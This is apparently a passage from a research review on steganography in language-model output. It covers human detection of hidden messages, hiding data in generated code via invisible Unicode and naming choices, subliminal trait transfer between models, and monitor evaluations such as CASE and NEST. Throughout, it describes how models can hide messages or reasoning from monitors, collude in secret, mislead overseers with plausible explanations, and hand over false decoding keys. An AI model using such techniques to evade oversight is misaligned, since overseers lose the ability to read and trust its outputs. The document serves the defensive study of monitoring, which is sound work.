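Perfectly secure schemes remove the conflict if the cover text comes from the same model, because their stegotexts read exactly as well, on average, as the model's other output. No reader could then do better than guessing, since the limit on text-only tests also applies to people.

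Bai and colleagues argue that people notice some bad stegotexts that classifiers miss. They give two examples, one unreadable and one irrational, that five older detectors confidently classified as ordinary text. A person would plausibly do better, since those detectors learned word patterns and captured little of the meaning. But Bai and colleagues report no test with readers, and two examples chosen because the detectors failed on them can't show how often people would succeed.

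They also consider very short tweets almost impossible for people to judge, again without testing anyone. For example, "Yep thats a good thing" is one of their stegotexts, and "No I did not get it" is a real tweet.

Readers should have a better chance of detecting hidden messages in longer texts. Bihani and Rayz observed in 2022 that hiding methods tried to make each sentence coherent but ignored the coherence of the whole document. Someone reading the full page could notice that it contradicted itself or drifted off the subject, which a detector that scores one sentence at a time would miss. This advantage shrinks as models get better at writing long, coherent texts.

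### A political attack inside a recipe

Norelli and Bronstein (2025), in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, hid whole paragraphs, whereas the secrets in TrojanStego were four letters long. In their main example, they hid a passage accusing Julius Caesar of tyranny in a recipe for roast boar, and also in a speech praising Caesar. Each text has as many tokens as the passage it hides. Anyone with the secret key and the same model can recover the original exactly. Both hiding and recovering the text take seconds with a modest open model on a laptop.

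A reader therefore can't tell what else the recipe contains from how believable it is. Norelli and Bronstein describe how a company could exploit this by hiding an unrestricted model's answers inside a chatbot's polite refusals, so that anyone checking the published replies would see only the refusals.

Norelli and Bronstein say that people would find both the original and the disguise plausible, but they measured probability under a language model. They cut 1,000 Reddit posts and comments to 85 tokens each and used Llama 3 8B to calculate each one's probability. They then chose three of these texts, one of average probability, one two standard deviations above average and one two standard deviations below, and hid each in 100 different disguises. The disguises' probabilities fell within the range of the real posts and comments, while those of random words and random characters fell outside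 it. On average, though, the disguises were less probable than the texts they hid.

That range is a lenient standard because Reddit posts vary widely. A clumsy recipe can be as probable as a post full of slang and still look strange among recipes. The boar recipe calls for "garlic herb crêotes", and the speech says of Caesar that "He should in no way been killed". Only a test with people could show whether readers would take these for typing errors or become suspicious.

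The quality of the disguise also depends on what it hides. Hiding a chess game or a piece of computer code produced sensible text, but hiding a sonnet in Roman dialect or a string of random-looking characters produced gibberish, because the model could not predict them well and this forced unlikely words into the disguise. A reader therefore has a better chance of noticing an encrypted message sent this way than one in plain English.

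Norelli and Bronstein show that a sender under pressure to confess could hand over a false key that decodes the disguised text into some other believable text. The overseer would have no assurance that the decoded message was the real one.

### Recognising the author and recognising the message

Someone who uses language models every day may learn to recognise their prose. This skill helps them find stegotexts only when people wrote the cover texts, and the trained classifiers in the previous section have the same limitation.

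A reader who flags 95% of machine-written texts and 5% of human ones detects 95% of stegotexts with a 5% false-positive rate if people wrote the cover texts. If the same model wrote the cover texts and its stegotexts have the same style, the reader flags 95% of both, which is no better than guessing.

Knowing one model well could be more useful. Someone who reads the same chatbot's answers every day might notice that they have become shorter or contain strange capital letters, the kinds of cue available in Meier and colleagues' test. But an ordinary software update can also change a model's style, so the reader would still have to find out what caused the change.

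None of the three human studies shows how much expertise matters. Wu and colleagues treated a bachelor's degree as evidence of enough expertise in language processing, and Zhou and colleagues chose people with master's degrees, but neither team compared its readers with others. A test of expertise would have to use cover texts from the same model and ask readers directly about hidden messages.

### How many judgements a study needs

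A small advantage over guessing is hard to measure. Suppose readers are right 55% of the time when guessing would give 50%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the study's power) and accept a 5% chance of announcing one that does not exist. The number of independent judgements they need is

n = ( 1.96 · √(0.50 · 0.50) + 0.84 · √(0.55 · 0.45) )² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780.

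The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% chance of a false result and the 80% chance of detecting a real ability. With 780 judgements, readers who only guess will score above about 53.5% in 2.5% of studies and unusually low in another 2.5%. Readers whose true rate is 55% will score above 53.5% about 80% of the time.

| Study | Raters | Texts | Question | Result |
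|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 3 | Not stated | How fluent, coherent and relevant is it? | No detection rate |
| Zhou and colleagues | 5 | Not stated | How fluent, coherent and relevant is it? | No detection rate |
| Meier and colleagues, paired | 3 | 100 pairs | Which answer came from the compromised model? | 86% and 91% correct |
| Meier and colleagues, individual | 3 | 200 | Did this come from a compromised model? | 80% and 79% correct |

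Raters in the two quality studies did not judge whether texts contained hidden messages, so more raters would not have shown whether readers can detect them. Meier and colleagues' samples are well below 780 but large enough to detect the big effects they found. Even with 100 pairs, a score of 91% correct implies a true rate of roughly 84% to 95% for these annotators and this kind of text.

The same samples would be too small to support a claim that readers can't tell the difference. With 100 pairs, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an advantage over guessing only if the true hit rate is about 64% or more. With 200 individual texts, the hit rate must be about 60% or more. A better-hidden message that readers caught 55% of the time would probably be judged undetectable in such a study.

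Adding raters who read the same texts only partly solves the problem. Three people judging 100 pairs give 300 answers, but a pair with an obvious misspelling is easy for all three, so the answers are not independent. If the correlation between raters' answers on the same pair were 0.5, the 300 answers would provide about as much information as 150 independent ones. A study meant to detect small advantages would need many different texts and many readers, since 780 judgements from one person mainly measure that person's skill.

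## Hidden content in generated code

Code has to make sense to people and run on a computer, so it has less room than prose for a hidden message, and the overseer can check it in ways that are not possible with prose.

Writers can nearly always reword prose, but programmers have fewer choices because one misplaced bracket can stop the whole program. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example `for (i=0; i<n; i++) sum+=array[i]`. The first few tokens largely determine the rest, so a person and a model would probably finish the line the same way.

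A model can still vary some parts of its code without changing what the program does. These include comments, most layout, and variable names, such as `total` or `result`. Statements that don't depend on each other can also come in any order. Five such statements have 120 possible orders, so their order alone can carry up to 6.9 bits.

### How much fits in a program

The best measurements come from research on watermarks, which are hidden signals that a company adds to a model's output so that it can recognise that output later. A watermark detector normally needs the company's secret key, so its success shows how much signal the code can carry, not how easily an outsider would notice it.

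In code, as in prose, the amount of data that can be hidden depends on how unpredictable each token is, which entropy measures in bits. A scheme that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged cannot hide more bits, on average, than the total entropy of the text. *WaterMod* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports lower average entropy per token for programming problems than for news-style text.

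*Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) examines which tokens have high entropy in Python programs generated by StarCoder, an open code model. From the lowest entropy threshold to the highest, the share of names among the tokens above the threshold rose from 26% to 63%, and the share of reserved words such as `if` and `for` rose from 12% to 20%. Line breaks and indentation almost disappeared from this group. Layout was nearly always predictable for the model, so unusual layout would stand out more than an unusual name.

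These measurements allow a rough estimate of capacity. StarCoder's solutions to the standard HumanEval problems averaged 59 tokens. The highest entropy threshold that Lee and colleagues tried in their main experiments was 1.2, or about 1.7 bits if they used natural logarithms. If 12 of the 59 tokens had exactly this entropy and the rest were fixed, the program could hold about 21 bits, enough for four letters. At the 4 bits per token of Huang and colleagues' prose samples, 59 tokens would hold 236 bits. The 12 tokens are an assumption, but the gap would still be large with 20.

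Longer programs can hold more hidden data. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) reports an average capacity of 92 bits per program for GPT-4.1's solutions to 250 Python problems, and 52 bits for those of Llama 4 Maverick, which wrote shorter code. The method repeats each bit so that the watermark survives edits. It stored each bit about 2.9 times in GPT-4.1's programs, which leaves about 32 different bits per program. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would need eight programs, or three without the repetition, and a coding agent can easily write that many in an afternoon.

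A sender who wants more room to hide a message in code may have to accept more broken code. Lee and colleagues tested a watermark called EXP-EDIT, which doesn't distort the model's probabilities. On three sets of Python problems, a detector with the key had an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.55, so even the intended reader could barely find the signal. At a higher temperature the AUROC rose to about 0.74, but the share of correct HumanEval solutions fell from 34% to 19%. StarCoder's share was just as low at that temperature without a watermark, so the temperature caused the drop. A current model might make few extra errors at the higher temperature, and its sender would then have more room with little loss of correctness.

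### Code that looks different to people and compilers

Boucher and Anderson (2023) described Trojan Source, the best-documented way to hide something in source code. They encoded each program so that it "appears different to a compiler and to the human eye" (quoted in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, 2026).

The method relies on invisible control characters in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. These controls are meant for mixing right-to-left scripts, such as Arabic and Hebrew, with left-to-right ones. An editor follows them and rearranges the text on the screen, while a compiler processes the characters in the order they are stored. Most compilers accept the controls inside comments and quoted text. A reviewer may therefore see a safety check that the compiler treats as a comment.

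The hidden content here is a different program that the compiler acts on, unlike a secret message between two prisoners. The same trick could affect people who supervise coding agents. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* points out that a user who approves a command with administrator rights may be approving a different command from the one on the screen.

*What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) lists four kinds of character trick: reordering, characters with no visible shape, backspaces that remove text from the display, and look-alikes, such as a Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin one. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and 130 had no visible effect. Each of these 130 can carry about 7 bits, so a few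 dozen characters could hold more data than all the names in a short program. Some of the 130 may be visible in other software, so looking at a screen is a poor way for a reviewer to check for them.

A program can find all of these by checking each character's numeric code instead of its shape. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with a cleaned version, logging every character that the cleaning removes, and displaying invisible characters as visible codes. It also recommends checking the raw text before a model splits it into tokens, because otherwise the check and the model may process different text. Deleting every unusual character without a log would be a mistake, because some have legitimate uses in Arabic or Persian text and the log is evidence of what somebody tried to hide.

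### Normalising code before review

An overseer can convert every program to a standard form before anyone reviews or runs it. Software can do most of the conversion, and the overseer can then test whether the program still works. Prose can't be executed, so there is no equivalent test of whether a paraphrase kept its meaning.

| Step | What it removes | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the characters | Invisible characters, reordering controls, backspaces, look-alikes | Anything written in ordinary characters |
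| Reformat | Patterns in spacing and line breaks, misleading layout | Comments, names, order, logic |
| Strip comments | Messages in comments | Messages in quoted text that the program uses |
| Rename variables | Codewords and initial letters in those names | Names that other programs rely on |
| Sort independent statements | Messages in their order | Any order that affects the result |
| Run the same tests before and after | Nothing | Everything, but the overseer learns whether the earlier steps changed the program |

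Reformatting also helps against programs written to mislead a reviewer. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) mentions text that looks like a comment but isn't, and text indented so far that some editors don't show it. Software that reformats the code exposes both.

*PromptMark* (2026) watermarks code by making certain initial letters more common in a program's names. A detector that knows the letters can count the names that begin with them and look for an excess over ordinary code, where the share is 52% to 62%. Renaming the variables removes watermarks of this kind.

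Other signals remain detectable after renaming. Lee and colleagues took 273 watermarked programs and replaced variable names with random strings of two to five characters. With every variable name replaced, a detector with the key still had an AUROC of about 0.8. The detector only had to decide whether a watermark was present, so it could combine whatever signal remained. Renaming would probably damage a long message more.

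A designer who expects names to be changed can hide content elsewhere in the code. *MCGMark* (2024), a watermark for tracing malicious code, avoids names, values and comments because people can easily change them. In programs generated by GPT-4.1, *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* had a robustness of 95.6% to 100% against most structural edits and 78.8% against reordering the terms in expressions. Both methods were built to survive changes, and a sender who expects an overseer to normalise code would want a method that does the same.

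None of the steps in the table changes the substance of the program, such as whether it uses a loop or a library function, which numbers it contains and how it divides up the work. Each of these choices can carry a few hidden bits. To remove those bits, the overseer would need another person or model to rewrite the program from a description of what it should do.

Running the tests can also reveal, by accident, that a program reads its own source code, which would justify a closer look. If the program behaves differently after the overseer strips its comments, either it was reading its source code or the software that stripped the comments made a mistake. Passing the tests proves much less, because tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

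### No detection rates for code

There seems to be no published study of how often human reviewers or monitor models find hidden messages in generated code. A later section describes an experiment that uses a programming task, but the model hides a secret in its reasoning rather than in the program.

Results from prose may not carry over to code. Many detectors and readers of prose succeed partly by recognising a machine's style, and short programs have little style to recognise. Lee and colleagues tried six detector set-ups for machine-written text on StarCoder's Python solutions and got AUROCs from 0.43 to 0.61, at best only a little better than guessing. GPTZero, a commercial detector, reached 0.885 on whole classes, which are longer pieces of code whose human-written solutions averaged 352 tokens.

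Reviewers usually look for bugs, and a program with unusual variable names can be bug-free. They might find more hidden messages by asking why a name is odd or why a line is there at all. As with prose, a useful study would take its clean examples from the same model and ask reviewers directly about hidden messages. It should also test them on normalised code, because replacing the original names may remove the clue as well as the message.

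### Subliminal learning

A model's output can also carry a signal that nobody put there on purpose. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that one model can pass a preference to another through data that seems unrelated to that preference. They called this subliminal learning.

The experiment begins with a teacher model that has some trait, such as a love of owls. The researchers usually produce the trait with an instruction like "You love owls", though they can also train it in. The teacher then writes number sequences, code or step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers filter out anything that refers to the trait. They train a student, a copy of the same original model, on what remains, and then ask it neutral questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" For comparison, they train a second student on data from a teacher without the trait.

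The student often acquires the teacher's trait. Cloud and colleagues found this with animal preferences and with misalignment, a general tendency towards harmful behaviour. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) independently reproduced the effect in students trained on 10,000 filtered number sequences each. When the teacher preferred Donald Trump, the Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the student trained on ordinary sequences. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, but generally less strongly.

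Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, repeated the number, code and mathematical reasoning tasks with Qwen and added seven more, including listing minerals and summarising news stories. They found subliminal learning in every task, but its strength varied widely. News summaries passed on a preference for whales nearly 100% of the time but never passed on one for giraffes.

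### Looking for the trait in the data

Ordinary inspection is a poor defence against hidden content in generated code. Egan and colleagues filtered their data first with fixed rules and then with GPT-4.1, which they prompted to find references to the trait, but the student models still learned it. This doesn't show that GPT-4.1 would fail at every form of detection, since it was only prompted to find references and the remaining data may have contained none.

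As a statistical test, Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number sequences generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary sequences. It had an AUROC of 0.53. Some numbers, such as 123 and 678, were unusually common, but they were just as common in the ordinary data. The researchers concluded that the two sets were not meaningfully separable.

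That conclusion holds for single sequences but may be too pessimistic for a whole dataset. If the two kinds of sequence had the same distribution, students trained on them would turn out the same on average, so the distributions must differ whenever the trait is passed on. Small differences add up across sequences, as they do in prose. If the 0.53 is a real effect and the sequences are independent, then under the usual bell-curve model the average score over 1,000 sequences would separate the two teachers with an AUROC of about 0.99. But this classifier learned from labelled examples of the trait, and an overseer usually doesn't know which trait to look for.

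Egan and colleagues therefore looked for the trait in the students' parameters. They trained ten copies of the same model on ten datasets from one teacher and recorded how each copy's parameters changed. Each task changes the parameters in its own way, but the trait should change them in much the same way every time. Their method estimates the direction of the trait as

û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Multiplying by S⁻¹ plays down directions in which the datasets disagree. For each test, they estimated the direction from nine copies and applied it to the tenth.

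When the researchers pushed the tenth copy far along this direction, it began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. An overseer could learn the trait this way without guessing it first. A smaller adjustment removed the preference without reducing the model's performance on its task. But the method always returns some direction, even when there is no trait, and they tested it only on animal preferences in one model. It also requires several datasets from the same teacher and the ability to train on them, so it can't help someone reviewing a single program.

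### Why the student needs the same base model

Subliminal learning works mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues partly explained this by proving that, if the two share their starting parameters, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. But real training takes many steps, and a teacher that differs from the student only in its instructions has the same parameters as the untrained student, so their result cannot fully explain the effect.

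Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give a fuller explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity roughly as if someone had added a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to it at each step. This slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student trained to imitate those written numbers can do so by learning a similar shift, which also changes its answers about animals.

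They tested this by removing the shift while the teacher wrote its sequences, but leaving the instruction in place. Nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared. The shift also explains why the trait rarely passes between different models, since each model has its own accidental link between owls and numbers. A vector from Qwen helped to predict Qwen's number sequences, but a vector from another model, OLMo, made those predictions worse.

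Other researchers have located the signal in particular tokens. Zur and colleagues proposed that some numbers and animal names are entangled, so that raising the probability of one also raises that of the other. Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect persists without entangled tokens and depends on a few places where teachers with different preferences would write different things. Hiding those places from the student during training removed the effect.

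The effect is also fragile. Most experiments on open models use LoRA, a method that freezes the model's parameters and trains a small add-on. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), transmission was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. Transmission also depended on the system prompt, the instruction given before the user's question. One Qwen student, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, named the wolf in 98% of its answers under the same prompt. Under Qwen's usual prompt, it named the wolf in 0.9% of its answers, less than the untrained model's 8.9%.

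Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral, and Nief and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1. But Cloud and colleagues found strong and consistent effects in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's training service, which doesn't disclose its method. Explaining the effect as a LoRA artifact therefore fits the open models well, but the evidence doesn't support extending that explanation to all models.

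### Is an unintended signal a message?

In Simmons's story, the prisoners agree on a plan and a way to hide it. A teacher model that writes number sequences has no plan, and the student model never decodes anything. The sequences therefore contain no message in the ordinary sense, and finding such a signal in them is not evidence that the two models are colluding.

In another sense the data do contain hidden information. Anwar and colleagues judge a text by whether it helps one model more than another, and here the data change a student with the right base model but not most students with other base models. The shared base model acts as a secret key. Picking one animal from a list of 16 takes only 4 bits, which the teacher spreads over 10,000 sequences. These few bits change the student's behaviour so much because they select a preference that the model could already express.

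The difference between an accidental signal and a deliberate one matters to an overseer mostly when choosing a remedy. Nobody is adapting an accidental signal to get past the checks, so training the student from a different base model will usually stop it. Nief and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit the same mechanism deliberately. The attacker could then choose a base model and training settings that transmit the signal well. Normalising the code might weaken the signal, since it erases many of the small choices in which teachers differ. This would be easy to test by training one student on a teacher's original programs and another on the normalised versions.

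## Monitor models against encoding models, from GPT-2 to 2026

An overseer can ask a language model to read far more text than a person could and report anything suspicious. But a model that understands language well enough to be a good monitor may also be good at hiding messages. Whether monitoring stays useful as models improve depends partly on which grows faster, their ability to detect hidden messages or their ability to write them.

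### Secret collusion in 2024

In 2024 Motwani and colleagues introduced CASE (Collusion and Steganographic Evaluation), a set of tests. Some measure a single skill in a single model. Others put several models in a group, often with a monitor reading their messages, and a few imitate real situations. In one of these, an AI agent has learned confidential investment information from its training data and passes it to a user in text that looks harmless.

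The skills that models need depend on the encoding. To hide a message by altering an existing text, two models only have to agree on where the message goes and how to read it. Perfectly secure schemes require much more, and Motwani and colleagues found that the models they tested had the necessary skills only to a limited degree.

The models may also have to agree on a code without discussing it in front of the overseer. Each can pick the option that seems most obvious, as two people who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main railway station. Economists call such an option a Schelling point. Motwani and colleagues tested models on simple cases of this.

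They also explain why agents might hide messages without any intention to deceive. Suppose that training rewards an agent for profit and penalises it for breaking the rules. Let G be the extra reward from colluding and H the penalty if the overseer notices. Open collusion then changes the agent's reward by G − H, which is a loss if H is larger than G. Secret collusion earns the full G, because in this simple version nobody notices it. If a monitor instead catches a share b of the secret collusion, the average gain is

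G − bH,

so hiding pays only when b is less than G/H. With a penalty 20 times the gain, a monitor with a detection rate above 5% would remove the incentive. A monitor with many false alarms would penalise honest agents too, so the overseer could not simply flag everything.

Motwani and colleagues tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and GPT-4 did markedly better than the others. According to Karpov's later summary in *NEST* (2026), GPT-4 passed on a secret in up to 26% of attempts. Motwani and colleagues concluded that the models' ability to hide messages was still limited but was outpacing overseers of equal capability.

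The 26% figure is hard to interpret as a result about monitoring, because an attempt can fail if the monitor notices the message, the sender garbles it or the receiver can't read it. A better model may therefore succeed more often just by making fewer mistakes, even if its stegotexts are no harder to detect.

A year later, *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, 2025) found that models could not normally encode even short messages without a monitor noticing. They could if they had a scratchpad the monitor didn't read and could agree on an encoding beforehand. The researchers judged that these abilities were probably not enough to get past a well-designed monitor at the time. This is reassuring only if the monitor reads everything the model writes, because any text it doesn't check can in effect serve as a private scratchpad.

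In *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models*, Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues (2025) described current models' steganographic abilities as rudimentary, but found that these abilities improved markedly when the models received explicit instructions for an encoding.

Mathew and colleagues showed that training pressure alone can also produce hidden signalling. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. But Karpov reports that a similar attempt to make a small Llama model develop encrypted messages failed.

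### Hiding numbers in first letters

Karpov's own study, NEST, is about encoded reasoning, in which a model has to work something out while hiding its reasoning in a text about something else. His first experiment tests only the hiding, by giving the model a list of numbers to encode.

Karpov tested 34 models from six families: Claude, GPT, Grok, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. He switched off their private reasoning and left out models that do not allow this, including the current Gemini models. Each model received an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast. The first letter of each sentence in its answer had to encode one digit, using a table of ten letters in the prompt. Together, the digits formed a regular sequence of numbers, such as 12, 15, 18 and 21, with 4 to 50 digits in total.

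The table shows the results for the three best models, with 101 to 110 trials in each case. The first figure is the average share of numbers the model encoded correctly, and the second is the share of trials without errors.

| Digits to hide | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grok Code Fast | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92%, 54% | 76%, 37% | 75%, 24% |
| 8 | 79%, 54% | 65%, 23% | 65%, 35% |
| 16 | 29%, 0% | 36%, 4% | 24%, 0% |
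| 26 | 19%, 0% | 20%, 1% | 18%, 0% |

Ordinary text would match about 6% of the digits by chance, and would match a whole four-digit sequence only about once in 80,000 trials. The models were clearly encoding something, but they made many more mistakes on longer sequences. In Karpov's table, the only perfect encodings at 16 digits or more came from Grok Code Fast, with about four in 106 trials at 16 digits and one in 106 at 26 digits, although he writes that no model produced any.

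Much of the difficulty came from numbers with more than one digit. When every number was a single digit, Opus 4.5 encoded 77% of the four-digit sequences and all of the eight-digit ones without error. The longer sequences were easier because only three sequences of eight single digits rise in regular steps (0 to 7, 1 to 8 and 2 to 9), which left the model little to work out. A receiver who knew this would learn less than 2 bits from the whole answer. The experiment therefore measures how well a model controls its first letters, and is a poor measure of how much it could communicate.

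### Newer models encode better but refuse more

Newer Claude models did better than older ones. Averaged over all lengths, the share of correct numbers rose from 0.43 for Opus 4 to 0.45 for Opus 4.1 and 0.55 for Opus 4.5. For the smaller Haiku models, it rose from 0.09 for Haiku 3 to 0.20 for Haiku 4.5.

The GPT models did not follow this pattern. GPT-4.1 scored 0.31, higher than both the older GPT-4 models and the newer GPT-5 models, which refused more often. GPT-5.2 refused in about 55% of trials. In 6 of its 644 trials, it refused and then encoded part of the sequence anyway. One of these answers begins by declining to help with hidden encoding, which would alert any overseer who read it.

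Low scores caused by refusals don't show that a model lacks the skill. In a separate test that required no counting, Karpov asked models to spell out ten characters with the first letters of sentences. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini made no errors in five attempts each. Claude Opus 4.7 refused and returned empty answers, so its ability is unknown. Refusals protect against a user who asks for a hidden message. They offer less protection if someone fine-tunes the model to stop refusing, or if the model has learned to hide messages without being asked.

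The same test included two encodings that used invisible characters and double spaces. None of the four models that attempted them reproduced even 10% of the message. Without tools, the models did worst on the encodings that a simple program detects most easily.

### What a fixed monitor missed

The monitor in NEST was always Claude Sonnet 4.6. It read the question and the answer and reported separately whether it found a hidden message, open reasoning about another task, or a refusal.

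In Karpov's results for number sequences from three leading models, the monitor failed to report a hidden message in at least 88% of answers in every group, and in more than 99% of the single-digit sequences from GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. Some missed answers in the other groups may have been failed attempts at encoding, with little to find. This can't explain the result for Opus 4.5, which encoded 97% of its single-digit numbers correctly.

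The monitor's instructions list patterns in the first letters of words or sentences among the signs of a hidden message, although Karpov describes the monitor as having no hint about the encoding. The monitor probably missed the messages because the letters did not spell anything and looked as meaningless as the first letters of an innocent answer. In one example, the letters D, M, T, P, C, R, F and B stand for the numbers 1 to 8.

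The study gives no false-positive rate for the monitor, but this matters less than usual because the detection rate was so low. Even with no false positives, an overseer using this monitor would have done at most 12 percentage points better than guessing, and at most about one point better on the single-digit sequences from Opus 4.5.

Counting the first letters of sentences might have worked better. The digits corresponded to just ten letters: A, B, C, D, F, M, P, R, S and T. According to Karpov, these begin about 55% to 60% of English words. If they begin sentences equally often, all eight sentences of an innocent answer would start with one of them only about 1% to 2% of the time. Every sentence in a correct eight-digit stegotext does, so a program given the ten letters could catch all such texts with that false-positive rate. An overseer who did not know the letters could still notice,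 over a batch of answers, that no sentence began with "I", "H" or "W".

This comparison depends on Karpov's particular set of letters, and a false-positive rate of 1% is still too high when hidden messages are rare. But the text did contain usable evidence, which suggests that the monitor failed because of how it processed the text.

### Trying to reason in secret

In Karpov's second experiment, the models had to solve a problem while answering an unrelated question and hide their working in the first letters of the answer's sentences. The problems were sums, longer arithmetic expressions, equations and mazes. He tested Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, along with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini.

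He adjusted the difficulty for each model so that it could solve nearly all the problems by reasoning openly but usually failed when it had to answer at once. He also let each model write 400 full stops before its answer, which gave it more computation without letting it write any reasoning. If the full stops helped as much as the hidden working, there would be no reason to think the model was using the hidden working.

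A trial counted as a success only if all of these conditions held:

- the model's answer was correct;
- the monitor did not detect anything;
- the model failed the same problem when it answered at once;
- the model also failed it after writing the full stops.

There were 18 combinations of model and problem type, with 50 problems in each. The success rate never exceeded 11% and was zero in most combinations. Models that solved the problems tended to reason openly, and the monitor caught them. Most of the answers that got past the monitor had wrong solutions.

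Karpov also compared the hidden working with the full stops on problems that the model solved in only one of the two ways.

| Model | Only hidden working succeeded | Only full stops succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11 | 14 |

The full stops were clearly better for the Claude models, but the difference for the two GPT models was small enough to be chance. The gap also varied between runs. When Karpov repeated two of the problem types without the table of letters and digits, the result for Opus 4.6 was 1 against 5. Neither run showed any sign that the hidden working helped.

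He concludes that the models failed because they had to reason and encode at the same time, and that the encoding had enough room. The second claim is doubtful. In one set of problems, Opus 4.6 had to add 25 three- or four-digit numbers. Writing down every running total would take about 100 digits, and therefore about 100 sentences, in what was supposed to be a normal answer. A model might fail at this even if it could reason and encode at the same time.

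Some models could have used an encoding that fits more letters into the same amount of text. In the ten-character test, GPT-5.4 reproduced 98% of a message using the first letter of every word. Karpov used only sentence initials for the reasoning problems, because no other encoding worked for nearly all the models. The results therefore show that prompting did not produce useful hidden reasoning through sentence initials. As Karpov acknowledges, prompting also can't reveal abilities that appear only after further training.

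A model can also evade a monitor without hiding a message. Karpov distinguishes steganography from "gaslighting", in which the model gives a plausible but misleading explanation, and from "dog-whistling", in which readable text hints at an attitude. He reports that when Anthropic prompted and trained models to evade a monitor, they mainly used gaslighting. Such text contains no hidden message to detect, so the monitor would have to judge whether the explanation was true.

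### Separating the sender's failures from the receiver's

*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) addresses the ambiguity in the GPT-4 result by checking separately whether the sender had encoded a message and whether the receiver could read it.

Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash were asked to hide phrases of up to 20 characters in answers to ordinary requests. The models could reason privately first, and only their final answers counted. Each model wrote 400 answers under each of six encoding rules, for a total of 7,200 across the three models. Each then tried to decode its own answers. A program given the correct phrase also searched each answer for it, using a fixed list of possible patterns.

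The models recovered the phrase from 4,821 answers, or 67%. They failed on about 2,370 others, but the program found the phrase in 168 of these, so at least 7% of the failures happened because the receiver missed a phrase that was there. The true share could be higher, since the program recognised only the patterns on its list. In 946 other answers, the models recovered the phrase although the program found neither a listed pattern nor the phrase written out openly.

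Many of the patterns surprised the researchers. The rule for binary code, for example, told the models how to turn letters into ones and zeros but not where to put them. In many of Gemini's answers, successive words had odd or even lengths to match the ones and zeros. After examining the answers, Tailor and colleagues added checks for six such patterns and found another 706 encoded phrases, 675 of them in Gemini's answers. They also ran the new checks on 1,500 answers using the wrong phrases and got no matches, so the 706 matches are unlikely to be coincidences.

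The new checks also moved Gemini from last to first in the ranking. The share of its answers with confirmed encodings rose from 43% to 71%, compared with 50% for GPT and 47.5% for Claude. Comparisons between generations of models also depend on the checks, because a newer model may look worse at encoding when it is using a pattern that nobody has checked for.

### Why some models could not read the messages

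Tailor and colleagues then gave all three models the same encoding rule and the same 158 answers with patterns in the word lengths, nearly all written by Gemini. Gemini recovered 157 of the phrases, GPT recovered 19 and Claude recovered one.

The main difficulty was extracting the pattern of ones and zeros. In a further test with 12 of these answers, the researchers told GPT and Claude exactly how and where to look, but neither model extracted the pattern correctly from any of them. When the researchers supplied the correct ones and zeros, GPT decoded all 12 phrases and Claude decoded 11. A short program can count letters without error, so an overseer could improve a monitor model by giving it one, without waiting for a more capable model.

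Gemini did not always read the messages letter by letter. When the researchers edited an answer so that it encoded a completely different phrase, Gemini returned the new phrase in 48 of 49 cases. When they changed only one letter, it returned the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases and the altered phrase in four. For example, it read "meeia molds us" as "media molds us". It may have been correcting an apparent spelling mistake. Such corrections would help a receiver with ordinary phrases but not with a password, where a wrong letter can't be guessed from the rest.

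### Noticing a message without decoding it

Tailor and colleagues also gave a monitor model only the request and the answer, and had it rate from 0 to 10 how unusual the answer seemed. Its ratings distinguished Gemini's answers containing word-length patterns from Gemini's ordinary answers to the same requests with an AUROC of 0.98. The encoding had damaged the prose, as in the phrase "huge gains via huge news deals made now with few bad weeks".

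The AUROC was only 0.72 for another pattern, in which each word stood for a one or a zero depending on whether its first letter came from the first or second half of the alphabet. Both comparisons used about 65 ordinary answers, too few to show that a false-positive rate is below about 5%.

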